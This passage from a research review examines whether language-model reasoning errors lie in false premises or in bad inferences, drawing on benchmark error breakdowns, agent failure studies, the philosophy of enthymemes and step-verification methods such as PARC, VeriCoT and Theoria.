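The logic subsets provide little evidence of how often models get facts wrong. The deduction problems, for example, are designed to exclude outside knowledge, so a solver doesn't need to recall facts. The science subsets are a better guide to ordinary questions, although even they consist of multiple-choice exam questions that supply some of the facts.

The shares also come from a deliberately mixed pool of solutions, written by models ranging from Claude 4.5 Sonnet down to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues selected the solutions so that about half were flawed. The table therefore does not give any particular model's error rate, and a strong model could have quite a different mix of errors.

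### Which errors survive checking

Multiplying each error type's share by the rate at which checkers miss it gives an estimate of the errors that remain after checking. Out of 100 flawed biology solutions, 43.5 begin with a knowledge error. The four PRMs that did best on LSR-Ben miss 67.2% of knowledge errors on average, so they would miss about 29 of these. Doing the same for the other types gives a total of 57 missed errors, of which 32 (56%) are false premises. The table shows the same calculation for the other sciences and for the four best critic models.

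| Subject | All first errors: premise / logic | Missed by PRMs: premise / logic | Missed by critics: premise / logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 49% / 26% | 56% / 23% | 48% / 23% |
| Computer science | 48% / 39% | 53% / 36% | 47% / 37% |
| Physics | 32% / 44% | 36% / 41% | 30% / 40% |
| Chemistry | 23% / 29% | 25% / 26% | 19% / 23% |

Checking with a PRM raises the share of remaining errors that lie in a premise by two to seven percentage points. Checking with a critic lowers that share slightly, because critics miss computational errors more often than knowledge errors. The bigger difference is that PRMs miss about 55% of the errors in each science, while critics miss 27% to 31%.

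One serious weakness of the estimate is that it uses miss rates averaged over all nine subjects, and most of the logical errors come from the logic puzzles. If PRMs miss logical errors more often in biology than in puzzles, false premises make up a smaller share of the surviving errors than the table suggests. The share in biology also depends on the critic, and would be 55% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 43% with GPT-5.5. The evidence therefore supports saying that around half of the errors that survive checking in biology are false premises, but it does not show that checking in general tends to catch logical errors and miss false premises.

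### Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately

Instead of sorting errors into types, *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) gives every chain of thought two scores. GPT-4o splits the chain into steps, extracts the medical claim in each one and compares it with passages retrieved from medical textbooks. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that agree with the textbooks:

$$\text{KI} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i$$

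where *t* is the number of steps and *c* is 1 if a step agrees and 0 if it does not. A false aside therefore lowers the index by as much as a false fact that ruins the answer.

The score for reasoning, called Information Gain, measures how much the steps help a separate language model to predict the correct answer. It uses perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts a text perfectly and rises as the prediction gets worse. For a correct answer *A* with *N* tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the usual definition of perplexity after step *i* is

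$$\text{PPL}_i = P(A \mid Q, s_1, \dots, s_i)^{-1/N}$$

where *Q* is the question and the *s* terms are the steps so far. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\text{PPL}_{i-1} - \text{PPL}_i\right) = \frac{\text{PPL}_0 - \text{PPL}_t}{t}$$

The second equality holds because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The score depends only on the perplexity before the first step, the perplexity after the last step and the number of steps. If a model takes twice as many steps to reach the same final perplexity, its score halves, even if every inference is valid. After supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples), the average score in medicine fell from 0.39 to 0.22, which *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* treats as a loss of reasoning quality. The paper also notes that fine-tuning added redundant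 steps, which would lower the score by itself.

Information Gain does not measure validity either. In the Florida version of the Texas argument, the false figure of 39.53 million makes the correct answer, "Texas", easier to predict, so it would improve the reasoning score. The Knowledge Index would at least count the figure as wrong. The paper uses two scores partly because a step can be both informative and false.

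The result most relevant to premises is a reported correlation of 0.998 between the average Knowledge Index and average accuracy on five medical benchmarks, about 0.3 higher than the correlation for Information Gain. That figure appears to rest on four models:

| Starting model | Training | Accuracy | Knowledge Index | Information Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning | 38.07 | 56.49 | 2.249 |
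| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 31.48 | 54.29 | 2.309 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 52.79 | 63.40 | 2.347 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.02 | 64.23 | 2.348 |

These numbers give a correlation of 0.987. Using the accuracy of 54.06 that the paper's text gives for the last model reproduces the 0.998. But that model's five benchmark scores average 60.02, so 0.987 is correct.

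The discrepancy matters less than the small number of models. The four models are really two pairs, and most of the correlation arises because the pair built directly on Qwen2.5-7B had both better facts and better answers. The correlation for Information Gain is 0.70, but one benchmark dominates its average, with scores of about 9 when all the others are below 2. The pattern also doesn't hold on every benchmark. On PubMedQA, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 71.17 to 78.40 while its Knowledge Index fell from 59.69 to 54.95.

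Even a solid correlation would not give the share of errors that come from premises, because models with better knowledge may also reason better. A more direct method is to correct the premises and see which errors remain.

### Supplying the missing facts

In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called TRACK, which has 500 questions each on Wikidata facts, programming and mathematics. They broke each question into the facts needed to answer it and asked a model about each fact ten times. They counted a fact as known if the model's most common answer was correct. They then asked the full question both alone and with the facts the model had not known. An error that disappears when those facts are supplied probably came from a missing or false premise.

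The table gives the percentage of wrong final answers without and with the missing facts.

| Model | Wikidata | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 67.4 → 66.0 | 70.7 → 72.9 | 59.6 → 59.8 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 82.9 → 9.1 | 75.7 → 73.7 | 41.4 → 42.4 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 73.8 → 5.9 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 25.9 → 25.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 73.2 → 8.4 | 60.3 → 59.4 | 15.0 → 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.2 → 6.3 | 52.0 → 50.8 | 6.0 → 1.3 |

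For the Qwen models and GPT-4.1-mini, supplying the missing facts removed 87% to 92% of the errors on the Wikidata questions. In programming it removed almost none, and all the changes were within the margin of error. So the share of errors that lie in a premise can be close to nine tenths or close to zero, depending on the task.

Much of this contrast comes from the difference between the two sets of questions. The Wikidata questions are about the world as of September 2025, after the models' training data ended, so outdated premises were almost inevitable. The programming problems come from an older benchmark, and the models had already learned most of the functions involved. Most questions people ask models probably fall somewhere between the two.

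Supplying a fact doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Llama-3.2 11B barely improved on any of the tasks when given the facts, which could mean that it ignored them or could not reason with them. To tell which, Feng and colleagues also checked whether each model's reasoning agreed with every required fact. In programming, GPT-4.1-mini's reasoning agreed with them all in 72.7% of attempts, but only 36.8% of attempts had both the right facts and a working program. About half of its attempts with the right facts therefore failed, compared with about 1% in both Wikidata and mathematics.

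Some of those failed programs contain no bad inference. A program can fail because the model misunderstood the specification, which is arguably another false premise. But the required facts about the programming functions did not cause the failures.

A correct final answer can also hide a premise error. With the missing facts supplied, GPT-4.1-mini answered 93.7% of the Wikidata questions correctly, but its reasoning agreed with all the required facts only 71.5% of the time. The model may have skipped a fact in some cases and been right by luck in others, as in the Florida argument. Feng and colleagues describe how a model can mistake a former president for the current one and still be right, because the two happen to share the detail in question.

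Models sometimes failed to use facts they had given correctly when asked directly. Across the three tasks, the reasoning first went wrong at between 7.9% and 14.6% of the required facts, including both facts the models had given correctly and facts they had not. A false premise in a chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the right fact.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion from science problems. They extracted short factual statements from one model's reasoning and gave them to another model along with the question. With these facts, ordinary models could beat versions of themselves trained for reasoning by 10% or more. Facts from a reasoning model helped an ordinary model even when the ordinary model already knew them. Its difficulty was in recalling the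 relevant facts at the right time. (Choosing the relevant facts is itself part of the reasoning, though, so this method probably gives knowledge too much of the credit.)

The same team also produced the lowest estimate of how often the error lies in a premise. They ran o3-mini and o4-mini on a large set of science problems, first with little reasoning and then with a lot, and kept the 1,260 problems that at least one model got wrong the first time and right the second. In a sample of wrong answers to these problems, human reviewers attributed 90% to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. But the selection largely guarantees that result, because a model that can solve a problem just by thinking for longer must already have had the facts.

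Models do worse when facts are removed from the prompt. In *FinEval-KR* (2025), a test of financial reasoning, removing key knowledge reduced accuracy by about 28% for both GPT-4o and a much smaller Qwen model. The gap between the two models remained in every condition, so knowledge did not explain all of it. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025), no model answered every question correctly, even when given exactly the company records it needed. Missing facts cause many errors, but models still make some errors when they have the facts.

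### Whether the share grows as inference improves

If models get better at inference faster than they get better at recalling facts, false premises will account for a larger share of the remaining errors. In the LSR-Ben biology problems, halving the logical and computational errors and changing nothing else would raise the premise share from 49% to 58%. If false premises were also halved, their share would not rise. Li and colleagues found that training for reasoning also helps models recall relevant facts, so inference and recall may well improve together.

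The TRACK results offer a small test of whether stronger models fail mostly because they lack a fact. In mathematics, without the missing facts, Qwen-3 1.7B gets 41.4% of answers wrong, the larger Qwen models 25.9% and 15.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini 6.0%. Supplying the facts corrects essentially none of the errors of the two smallest models, 13% of those of Qwen-3 8B and 78% of those of GPT-4.1-mini. This is the expected pattern if stronger models do fail mostly for that reason, but mathematics is only one of the three tasks, and the improvement for Qwen-3 8B is within the margin of error. Stronger models may also be better at using the facts they receive. And the "facts" in the mathematics problems are intermediate results, such as the length of one side of a triangle, so supplying them does some of the inference.

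Another test is to have software do the deduction. In *DeonticBench* (2026), models translate legal rules and the facts of a case into Prolog, a programming language that derives the conclusions. On hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, the main error in housing law and immigration appeals was choosing the wrong rule or misinterpreting one. Errors about the facts of the case, such as a taxpayer's filing status, were especially common in tax problems. Some errors were in arithmetic or programming, but many were in the premises the models gave Prolog.

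*CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026) describes a system for answering students' questions that also hands its deductions to a theorem prover. In 15 of the system's 23 failures over three rounds of a competition, it gave the correct answer but cited the wrong supporting premises. Because these were errors in identifying which premises mattered, they are not evidence of whether models state false ones.

Newer models still make inference errors when a problem supplies every premise. *HyperLogic* (2026) tests models such as Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 on difficult Chinese logic puzzles. In 50% to 64% of each model's errors, the model missed possibilities that the rules allowed or included ones they ruled out. The next largest category made up 12% to 26%. A language model classified the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the paper concludes that models are much better at reading the rules than at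 tracking what follows from them.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found elementary logical errors in proofs by the best models it tested. When the researchers asked the same models about those inferences one at a time, the models flagged every error and rated most of them trivial. This is encouraging for checking inferences, because the model can find its mistake without new information. But a model that has misremembered a premise, such as the population of Texas, may well misremember it again when asked to check.

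The share of errors that lie in a premise still depends heavily on what counts as a premise, as GPT-5's accounting errors show. Two annotators with a financial background reviewed these errors for *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic financial reasoning. In 39% of the errors, GPT-5 had set the problem up correctly but applied the wrong principle, and in another 31% it had confused two related concepts. Only 20% were calculation mistakes. A misstated accounting standard is a false premise. But if GPT-5 stated the standard correctly and applied it to a transaction the standard doesn't cover, the error could be either a bad inference or a false unstated premise that the standard applies. Depending on how the errors in the first two groups are classified, the premise share could be anywhere from very low to 70%.

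Longer reasoning can also build on an early error. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark that includes images, compares two versions of a Qwen model, one of which reasons at length before answering. In each of three fields, the researchers examined 25 questions that only the version without long reasoning got right. In mathematics and statistics, 18 of the 25 failures came from not delivering a proper final answer. In engineering and natural science, the long-reasoning version more often misidentified the problem early on, for instance by mistaking a device or curve for a more familiar type, and then developed a coherent but wrong solution. The sample is biased because the researchers chose questions where longer reasoning had hurt, but it shows that more and better inference does not by itself correct a false premise.

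There is some evidence that the share of errors that lie in a premise grows as inference improves, but no study has followed the same kinds of error across successive generations of models. Between REVEAL and LSR-Ben, the premise share is higher among the older models, which would suggest the reverse, but the two use such different questions that the comparison is almost worthless.

### False assumptions about files and environments

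AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and reading the results, also depend on premises about their environment. To fix a program, an agent needs to be right about which files exist, what they contain and which software is installed. It learns little of this in training and has to find out most of it during the task.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks by agents built on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each failure they identified the decisive error, the one that in hindsight determined the outcome, which was not necessarily the first. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people finalized them after reviewing the full record of each attempt. Zhao and colleagues attributed most of the failures to what they call epistemic errors. The term suggests mistakes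 about what is true or known, which would include false premises, but it could also cover misread evidence, so the finding does not show what share of the decisive errors were false premises. Counting only decisive errors, rather than every false statement, has the advantage of excluding mistakes that did not cause the failure.

Half of the failed attempts had made their decisive error by the seventh step, and half were past recovery by about the twelfth. It took until about the sixteenth step for half to show a visible sign of failure. These figures cover all decisive errors, not just false premises, but a false premise could stay hidden that long. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a program uses one configuration file can make a series of sensible edits to it, and each edit will look correct until a test fails.

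Records of an agent's errors don't always show what caused them, so *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) classifies failures by both symptom and cause. One symptom is "premise denial", in which an agent claims that the code a user asks about does not exist. This might happen because the search never reached the right file, or because the agent answered after reading almost nothing. Someone counting by symptom would record a false premise in both cases, rather than a failed search in the first and too little reading in the second.

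Agents have an advantage over a model answering from memory because they can often test a premise about their environment with a single command. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that coding agents succeeded more consistently if they gathered context before editing and did more to validate their work. This fits the idea that false assumptions cause many failures, although agents that look before they edit may also be better in other ways.

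## Finding the premises a step depends on

An agent can test an assumption about its files with a single command, but only if it has noticed the assumption. Similarly, a checker of written reasoning can find stated premises by reading, but unstated ones have to be supplied, usually by another language model that reads the argument. A generous enough reader can fill the gaps in any argument, however bad, so how a checker fills them affects whether it finds a bad inference, a false premise or nothing wrong.

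### Restating a bad inference as a false premise

One version of the Texas argument has the right figures, 29.53 million people for Texas and 39.24 million for California, but concludes that Texas has more people. Suppose a reader adds the hidden premise that if these figures are right, Texas has more people than California. The argument is now valid, and its only fault is that this premise is false.

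Adding a premise can make any bad inference deductively valid. *What is Wrong with Deductivism?* (Bermejo-Luque, 2020) describes how to write that premise as a conditional, with all the stated premises after "if" and the conclusion after "then". Including "probably" or "presumably" in the conclusion extends the method to arguments that were never meant to be conclusive. In the paper's example, someone sees John's car in front of his home and concludes that he is in. The argument is bad if the speaker means that John must be at home, but good if the speaker means that he presumably is. Adding the premise that John is presumably in whenever his car is outside turns the good version into a deduction.

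An annotator who used the recipe freely could blame every error on a premise, which would make it meaningless to ask how many errors lie in premises. *Hidden* (2010), a conference paper on argumentation, similarly warns that an analyst who fills gaps with such conditionals may make even clearly invalid reasoning valid.

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, showed where the recipe runs out. The Tortoise accepts two statements from Euclid:

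- (A) Two things that both equal a third thing equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle both equal a third thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down, but still won't accept Z until it has granted (D), that if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

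Writing an inference down as a premise does not carry it out. Some philosophers conclude that the "if–then" statement has a different role from the other premises and so does not belong among them. Bermejo-Luque reports that others reply that a reconstruction is only a tool for judging an argument, and may include the statement if that helps. She considers this use harmless, though she rejects the view that people always intend their arguments as deductions. In practice, the dialogue implies that a checker must apply some rules without first listing them as premises, or it will never finish, and its designer has to choose which ones.

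### What remains of the distinction

Philosophers call an argument with an unstated part an enthymeme. *Enthymemes* (2006) quotes an encyclopedia definition under which an enthymeme is invalid as written but becomes valid once the reader adds propositions that seemed too obvious to state. The conditional in the Texas example is not such a proposition, since nobody would find it obvious that the state with fewer people has more.

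The chapter *Enthymematic Arguments* gives a more exact account, in which the speaker assumes a version of the conditional that generalizes over the terms the argument repeats. "Texas" and "California" both recur, so the assumption is that any place with 29.53 million people has more people than any place with 39.24 million. A reader can reject that by comparing the two numbers, without knowing anything about the United States. But to test the original argument's hidden premise about dates, the reader has to find out where the two figures came from.

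A workable rule, then, is that a step contains a bad inference if logic, arithmetic or the meanings of words are enough to refute the missing statement, and a false hidden premise if refuting it takes facts about the world. Among GPT-5's accounting mistakes, applying a standard to a transaction it does not cover would count as a premise error, because someone has to consult the standard to find the mistake. This rule is one possible convention. *Enthymematic Arguments* itself prefers to call the unstated assumption a rule of inference rather than a missing premise.

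A more radical option is to stop rewriting arguments as lists of premises and conclusions. *The Problem of Missing Premises* suggests that the problem would then disappear, but adds that nobody seems to have pursued the idea seriously. This approach would be of little use to a program that has to check a chain of thought step by step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* says that even informal logic keeps separate requirements for premises and inferences.

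### Filling gaps automatically

Language models are good at producing missing premises. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and asked for two short chains of statements, one leading from the premise to the claim and the other to something neutral or contradictory. A parser then turned each sentence into a logical formula, other software matched phrases with similar meanings, and a solver tested whether the claim followed.

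A typical argument in the dataset gives "I look forward to reading comments" as a reason to believe that comment sections have not failed. The dataset supplies one premise that supports this step, that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work, and another that does not, that they always distract the writer from work. Both premises are about comments distracting people from work, and they differ mainly in whether the distraction is welcome.

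On 250 arguments of this kind whose claims should follow, the solver derived 27.6% of the claims with no added premise and 29.2% with the dataset's own helpful premise. Adding one premise generated by DeepSeek raised the figure to 48.0%, and adding three raised it to 56.0%. DeepSeek's premises could do better than the intended ones because the formulas contain "and" and "not" but never "if", so a claim follows only when its parts match parts of the premises. Premises that repeat the claim's wording will therefore do well whether or not they are true, and extra premises offer more chances of a match.

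In a follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), the same researchers told the model in advance whether the premise supported or attacked the claim and asked it for statements that fit that relation. For "landfills produce a lot of odor" and "landfills are bad for handling our trash", the model supplied "odor is a negative environmental impact". Adding four generated statements raised accuracy in sorting 420 pairs into support, attack and neither from 42.6% to 55.5%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the model had seen the right answer and wrote its premises to match.

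### Linking each step to earlier ones

Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem of invented premises by looking only at what the solution already contains. Their method, Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains (PARC), links each step to the earlier steps it uses. The premises of step *s* are the smallest set *P* of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. If *F* is 1 when a step can be verified and 0 when it cannot, the definition has two parts:

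$$F(s \mid P) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(s \mid P \setminus \{p\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } p \in P$$

The first part requires the set to be sufficient to verify the step, and the second requires every premise in it to be necessary, meaning that the step can't be verified if any one is removed.

In the original Texas argument, step 3 (Texas is bigger) links to the two population figures, and step 4 (the answer) links to step 3. The figures have no links because they don't depend on anything earlier in the argument.

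Once a language model has found the links, checking takes three passes:

1. The model looks at each step on its own for mathematical mistakes.
2. It checks whether the step is consistent with its linked premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
3. A program follows the links and marks any otherwise correct step that rests on a faulty one as a propagated error.

Asking a model for all of a step's premises at once worked better than asking about each pair of steps separately. Asking about pairs led models to include indirect dependencies, and it takes many more queries, since a ten-step solution has 45 pairs. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o's precision (the share of the premises it identified that were right) was 89% when it was asked for all premises at once and 75% when it was asked about pairs.

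Recall, the share of real premises found, matters more than precision because a missing premise can make a good step look unsupported, while an extra one adds some clutter. Mukherjee and colleagues report that even openly available models reach 90% recall, though this holds only for the larger ones. Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the premises across four mathematics datasets, and GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model found 89% to 95%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found only 60% to 73%. If a step has three premises and a model has a 90% chance of finding each one independently, it finds all three only 73% of the time.

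OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference answers for both links and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with it about the links in four samples and about the errors in five, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

The headline result is that models identify errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately when they see only the linked premises. The full results vary more, from a 5-point loss for the smallest Llama model on competition problems to a 17-point gain for the largest Qwen model on grade-school problems. In this breakdown of incorrect grade-school solutions, most of the improvement is on propagated errors. The figures are the percentage of steps of each kind that the model classified correctly.

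| Model | Earlier steps shown | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Linked premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | All | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | Linked premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

A model given the whole solution rarely detects when a sensible-looking step depends on an earlier mistake. If each step is linked to its premises, a program can follow the links from a step marked as wrong and flag everything that depends on it. But if the original error is marked as correct, the program won't flag the later steps that rely on it.

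Checking a step against only its premises also makes models more likely to flag correct steps as errors. On flawless solutions to competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and the smallest Llama model's fell from 90.6% to 51.0%. Better premise links would not help much, because Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o performed about as well with their own links as with the reference links.

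PARC would do little to catch the false Texas figure. Step 1 has no linked premises to contradict it and contains no calculation, so the model could catch the error only if it recalled the correct population. If it did, the links would correctly identify steps 3 and 4 as affected. PARC was designed for mathematics and does not look for unstated premises.

### Proving steps from generated premises

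VeriCoT (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) is a system that supplies unwritten premises. It uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to translate each step into first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements such as "every child who lives with a parent qualifies". A solver called Z3 then compares the step with everything VeriCoT has accepted so far. VeriCoT accepts the step if it follows from that material and reports a contradiction if the two conflict.

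Often the step neither follows nor creates a contradiction. The language model then writes supporting premises, drawing on the question, any documents and common sense, and the solver checks the step again. VeriCoT labels a step "ungrounded" if it still does not follow, and also reports steps that the model cannot translate.

The paper works through a question about welfare benefits. A document states that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. The chain of thought has four steps:

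1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023.

VeriCoT has accepted nothing at the start, so step 1 cannot follow from anything. The model finds the same information in the question and adds it as a premise, which makes the step follow trivially. Step 2 needs a connection between birth years and ages. The model supplies one from common sense, for any person *x* and year *y*:

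$$\text{age}(x, y) \le y - \text{birthYear}(x)$$

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, step 2 follows. Step 3 is not in the document, which sets a higher limit. The model adds the document's actual rule, and the solver derives step 3 from it, because anyone aged 18 or younger is also under 21. Step 4 follows from the first three steps without a new premise.

Feng, Weir and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have found a contradiction if step 2 had made Charlie at most 15. The premise above does not produce a contradiction by itself, because a 14-year-old satisfies both limits. The solver would find only that "at most 15" does not follow. For a contradiction, the model would also have to supply the premise that a person's age is at least the year minus the birth year minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17. The error VeriCoT reports can therefore depend on which true premises the model happens to write.

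The table shows how VeriCoT did on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Chains passed without generated premises | Chains passed with them | Right answers among those passed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sets of facts and rules (ProofWriter) | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (LegalBench-SARA) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

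Almost every chain leaves out something that strict logic requires. A version of VeriCoT without generated premises passed hardly any chains, even though it required steps based on documents or common sense only to be consistent with the rest. Most of the chains that the full version approves rely on premises that the original reasoning did not state.

Passing VeriCoT's check is good evidence of a right answer on ProofWriter, but it raises accuracy by only three points on the biomedical questions. Failing is weak evidence of a wrong answer, since about five in six of the tax-law chains that reached the right answer failed. Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure across the three sets, which Feng, Weir and colleagues take as a sign that models assume too much. Some of those failures presumably occurred because VeriCoT itself couldn't find or translate a true premise.

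The solver can certify only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises. In the original Texas argument, the question contains no population figures, so the model would have to supply the premise for step 1 itself. If it also puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million, it can add that figure as a premise. The new premise contradicts none of the others, step 1 follows from it, and the solver correctly proves the rest.

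To prevent this, another language model judges the generated premises. It checks whether premises attributed to a document come from it, and whether common-sense premises are acceptable. Without the judge, VeriCoT could accept a premise such as "the sky is purple" as long as it made a step follow. The judge approved 87% to 96% of the premises drawn from the question or documents. It approved 93.0% of the common-sense premises in the biomedical questions but only 83.9% in tax law, and judged roughly a fifth of the common-sense premises unnecessary. Because these scores are a language model's judgments, they don't measure how often the premises were true. VeriCoT makes the premises visible and checks them separately from the proof, but a model still has to judge whether they are true from memory or from the supplied text.

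### Requiring a licence for every change

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, make hidden premises visible without translating the reasoning into logic. Their system, also called Theoria, has a language model rewrite a solution as a series of states. Each state lists what the solution has established so far, along with a slot for the answer. Any change from one state to the next needs a licence of one of three types: a citation of a known result or definition, a computation, or a fact stated in the problem. Other models act as judges and check whether the licence covers the whole change:

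$$\Delta(S_{i-1}, S_i) \subseteq L(e_i)$$

Here Δ is the set of differences between two consecutive states, *e* is the evidence given for the step, and *L* is the set of changes that the evidence permits. Even if the new state is true, anything needed to apply the evidence must already be in the earlier state.

A solution might go from *ax* = 3*a* to *x* = 3 by dividing both sides by *a*, which is valid only if *a* is not zero. Under Theoria's rules, "*a* is not zero" must enter an earlier state through its own step, and a judge checks what licenses that step. The step is licensed only if something in the problem rules out zero. If the rewriting model leaves the condition out, the judge of the division should notice that a requirement is missing.

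The same rule blocks restating a bad inference as a premise. "If Texas has 29.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, then Texas has more" has no source to cite, does not appear in the question, and fails as a computation. Theoria does allow assumptions that experts normally leave unsaid. Such an assumption must be one that practitioners make by default, have a published source, and fully resolve the judge's objection. Theoria records it with the answer so that readers can dispute it.

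Saldivar and Slivinski tested the format on 95 machine-generated proofs from 15 fields, each proof containing one planted error. GPT-5.5 with web search checked the proofs in two setups, one with separate judges for individual changes and one with a single judge for the whole proof.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by judges of changes | Caught by whole-proof judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 (90.6%) | 20 (62.5%) |
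| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 (100%) | 18 (90.0%) |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 (95.0%) | 19 (95.0%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 (92.9%) | 13 (92.9%) |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 (100%) | 9 (100%) |

Saldivar and Slivinski explain the pattern by dividing missed errors into those the format never shows to the judge and those the judge sees but fails to recognise:

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{not shown}) + P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{judge misses it} \mid \text{shown})$$

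Rewriting a solution can reduce the first term by exposing hidden premises. Ordinary prose leaves a hidden premise out, so a judge reading the whole proof has to reconstruct the argument to notice the gap. In Theoria, the gap shows up as a change without a licence. Rewriting doesn't make a wrong sum or a misapplied theorem easier to spot, because the sum and the theorem's name are on the page in either format. To catch the misapplied theorem, the judge still has to know when the theorem applies.

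The result for hidden premises is large enough to take seriously (p = 0.008). The lack of a gain on arithmetic supports the explanation less than it seems to, because the whole-proof judge had already caught 19 of the 20 errors, leaving almost no room for improvement. Some of Theoria's advantage could also come from extra effort rather than its format, since its judges have specialised prompts and examine one change at a time, while the other method uses a single call for the whole proof. Planted errors may also make both methods look better than they are. In the PARC experiments, GPT-4o classified 86.7% of steps correctly in grade-school solutions with planted errors, but only 65.2% in solutions with natural errors.

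Theoria had no clear advantage on natural errors. Saldivar and Slivinski ran it on 185 expert-level questions, and it certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. Among the 105 answers that a whole-answer judge rated highest, 92.4% were right with Claude Opus as the judge and 93.3% with GPT-5.5. But the methods made different mistakes. Accepting only answers that both Theoria and one of these judges approved raised accuracy to between 95% and 96%, but left more than half the questions without a certified answer.

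Theoria also rejects many correct answers. On 65 graduate-level science questions, it certified 34 answers, 33 of them correct, but declined another 26 correct answers because it could not put the reasoning into steps its judges would accept. It certified only 7 of 22 answers in organic chemistry, where reasoning about a multi-stage synthesis is hard to fit into the format.

### Certain inferences from the wrong premises

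Proof assistants such as Lean provide the strongest available check on inferences. A mathematician or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every inference obeys fixed rules. This ends the Tortoise's demands, because the kernel applies its rules without anyone having to grant them as premises.

The kernel cannot check whether the assumptions and definitions fit the world. If someone enters 39,530,000 as the population of Texas and 39,240,000 as that of California, Lean can produce a valid proof that Texas has more people. Mathematical proofs seldom depend on such facts, but they do depend on a correct translation of the problem. If the formal statement differs from the original problem, the kernel may, in Saldivar and Slivinski's words, "flawlessly prove an incorrect theorem". VeriCoT has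 the same weakness when it mistranslates a step or a document.

Theoria avoids formal translation but can still misread the problem. Suppose a question asks for the probability of at most one head in three tosses of a fair coin, which is 1/2. If the first state records "at least one head", the answer will be 7/8 even if every later change has a proper licence. A separate judge compares the first state with the question and should catch a difference this plain, but Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that subtler misreadings can get past it. A term whose meaning drifts over several steps can also go undetected if no single step changes it enough for a judge to object.

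Misreadings were common enough in LSR-Ben's science problems for this to matter. Some would appear only in later steps, where Theoria's judges have another chance to compare them with the question. An error in the first state is more dangerous because the later steps can be fully consistent with it.

### Premises written after the answer

PARC, VeriCoT and Theoria start with a finished solution and work backwards to find the premises that support it. The model that produced the solution may have reached its answer another way. Uesato and colleagues warn of this for written steps, and the warning applies even more strongly to premises that another model adds later. None of the three papers tests whether the answer depended on the premises it checks, for example by changing a premise in the prompt to see if the answer changes.

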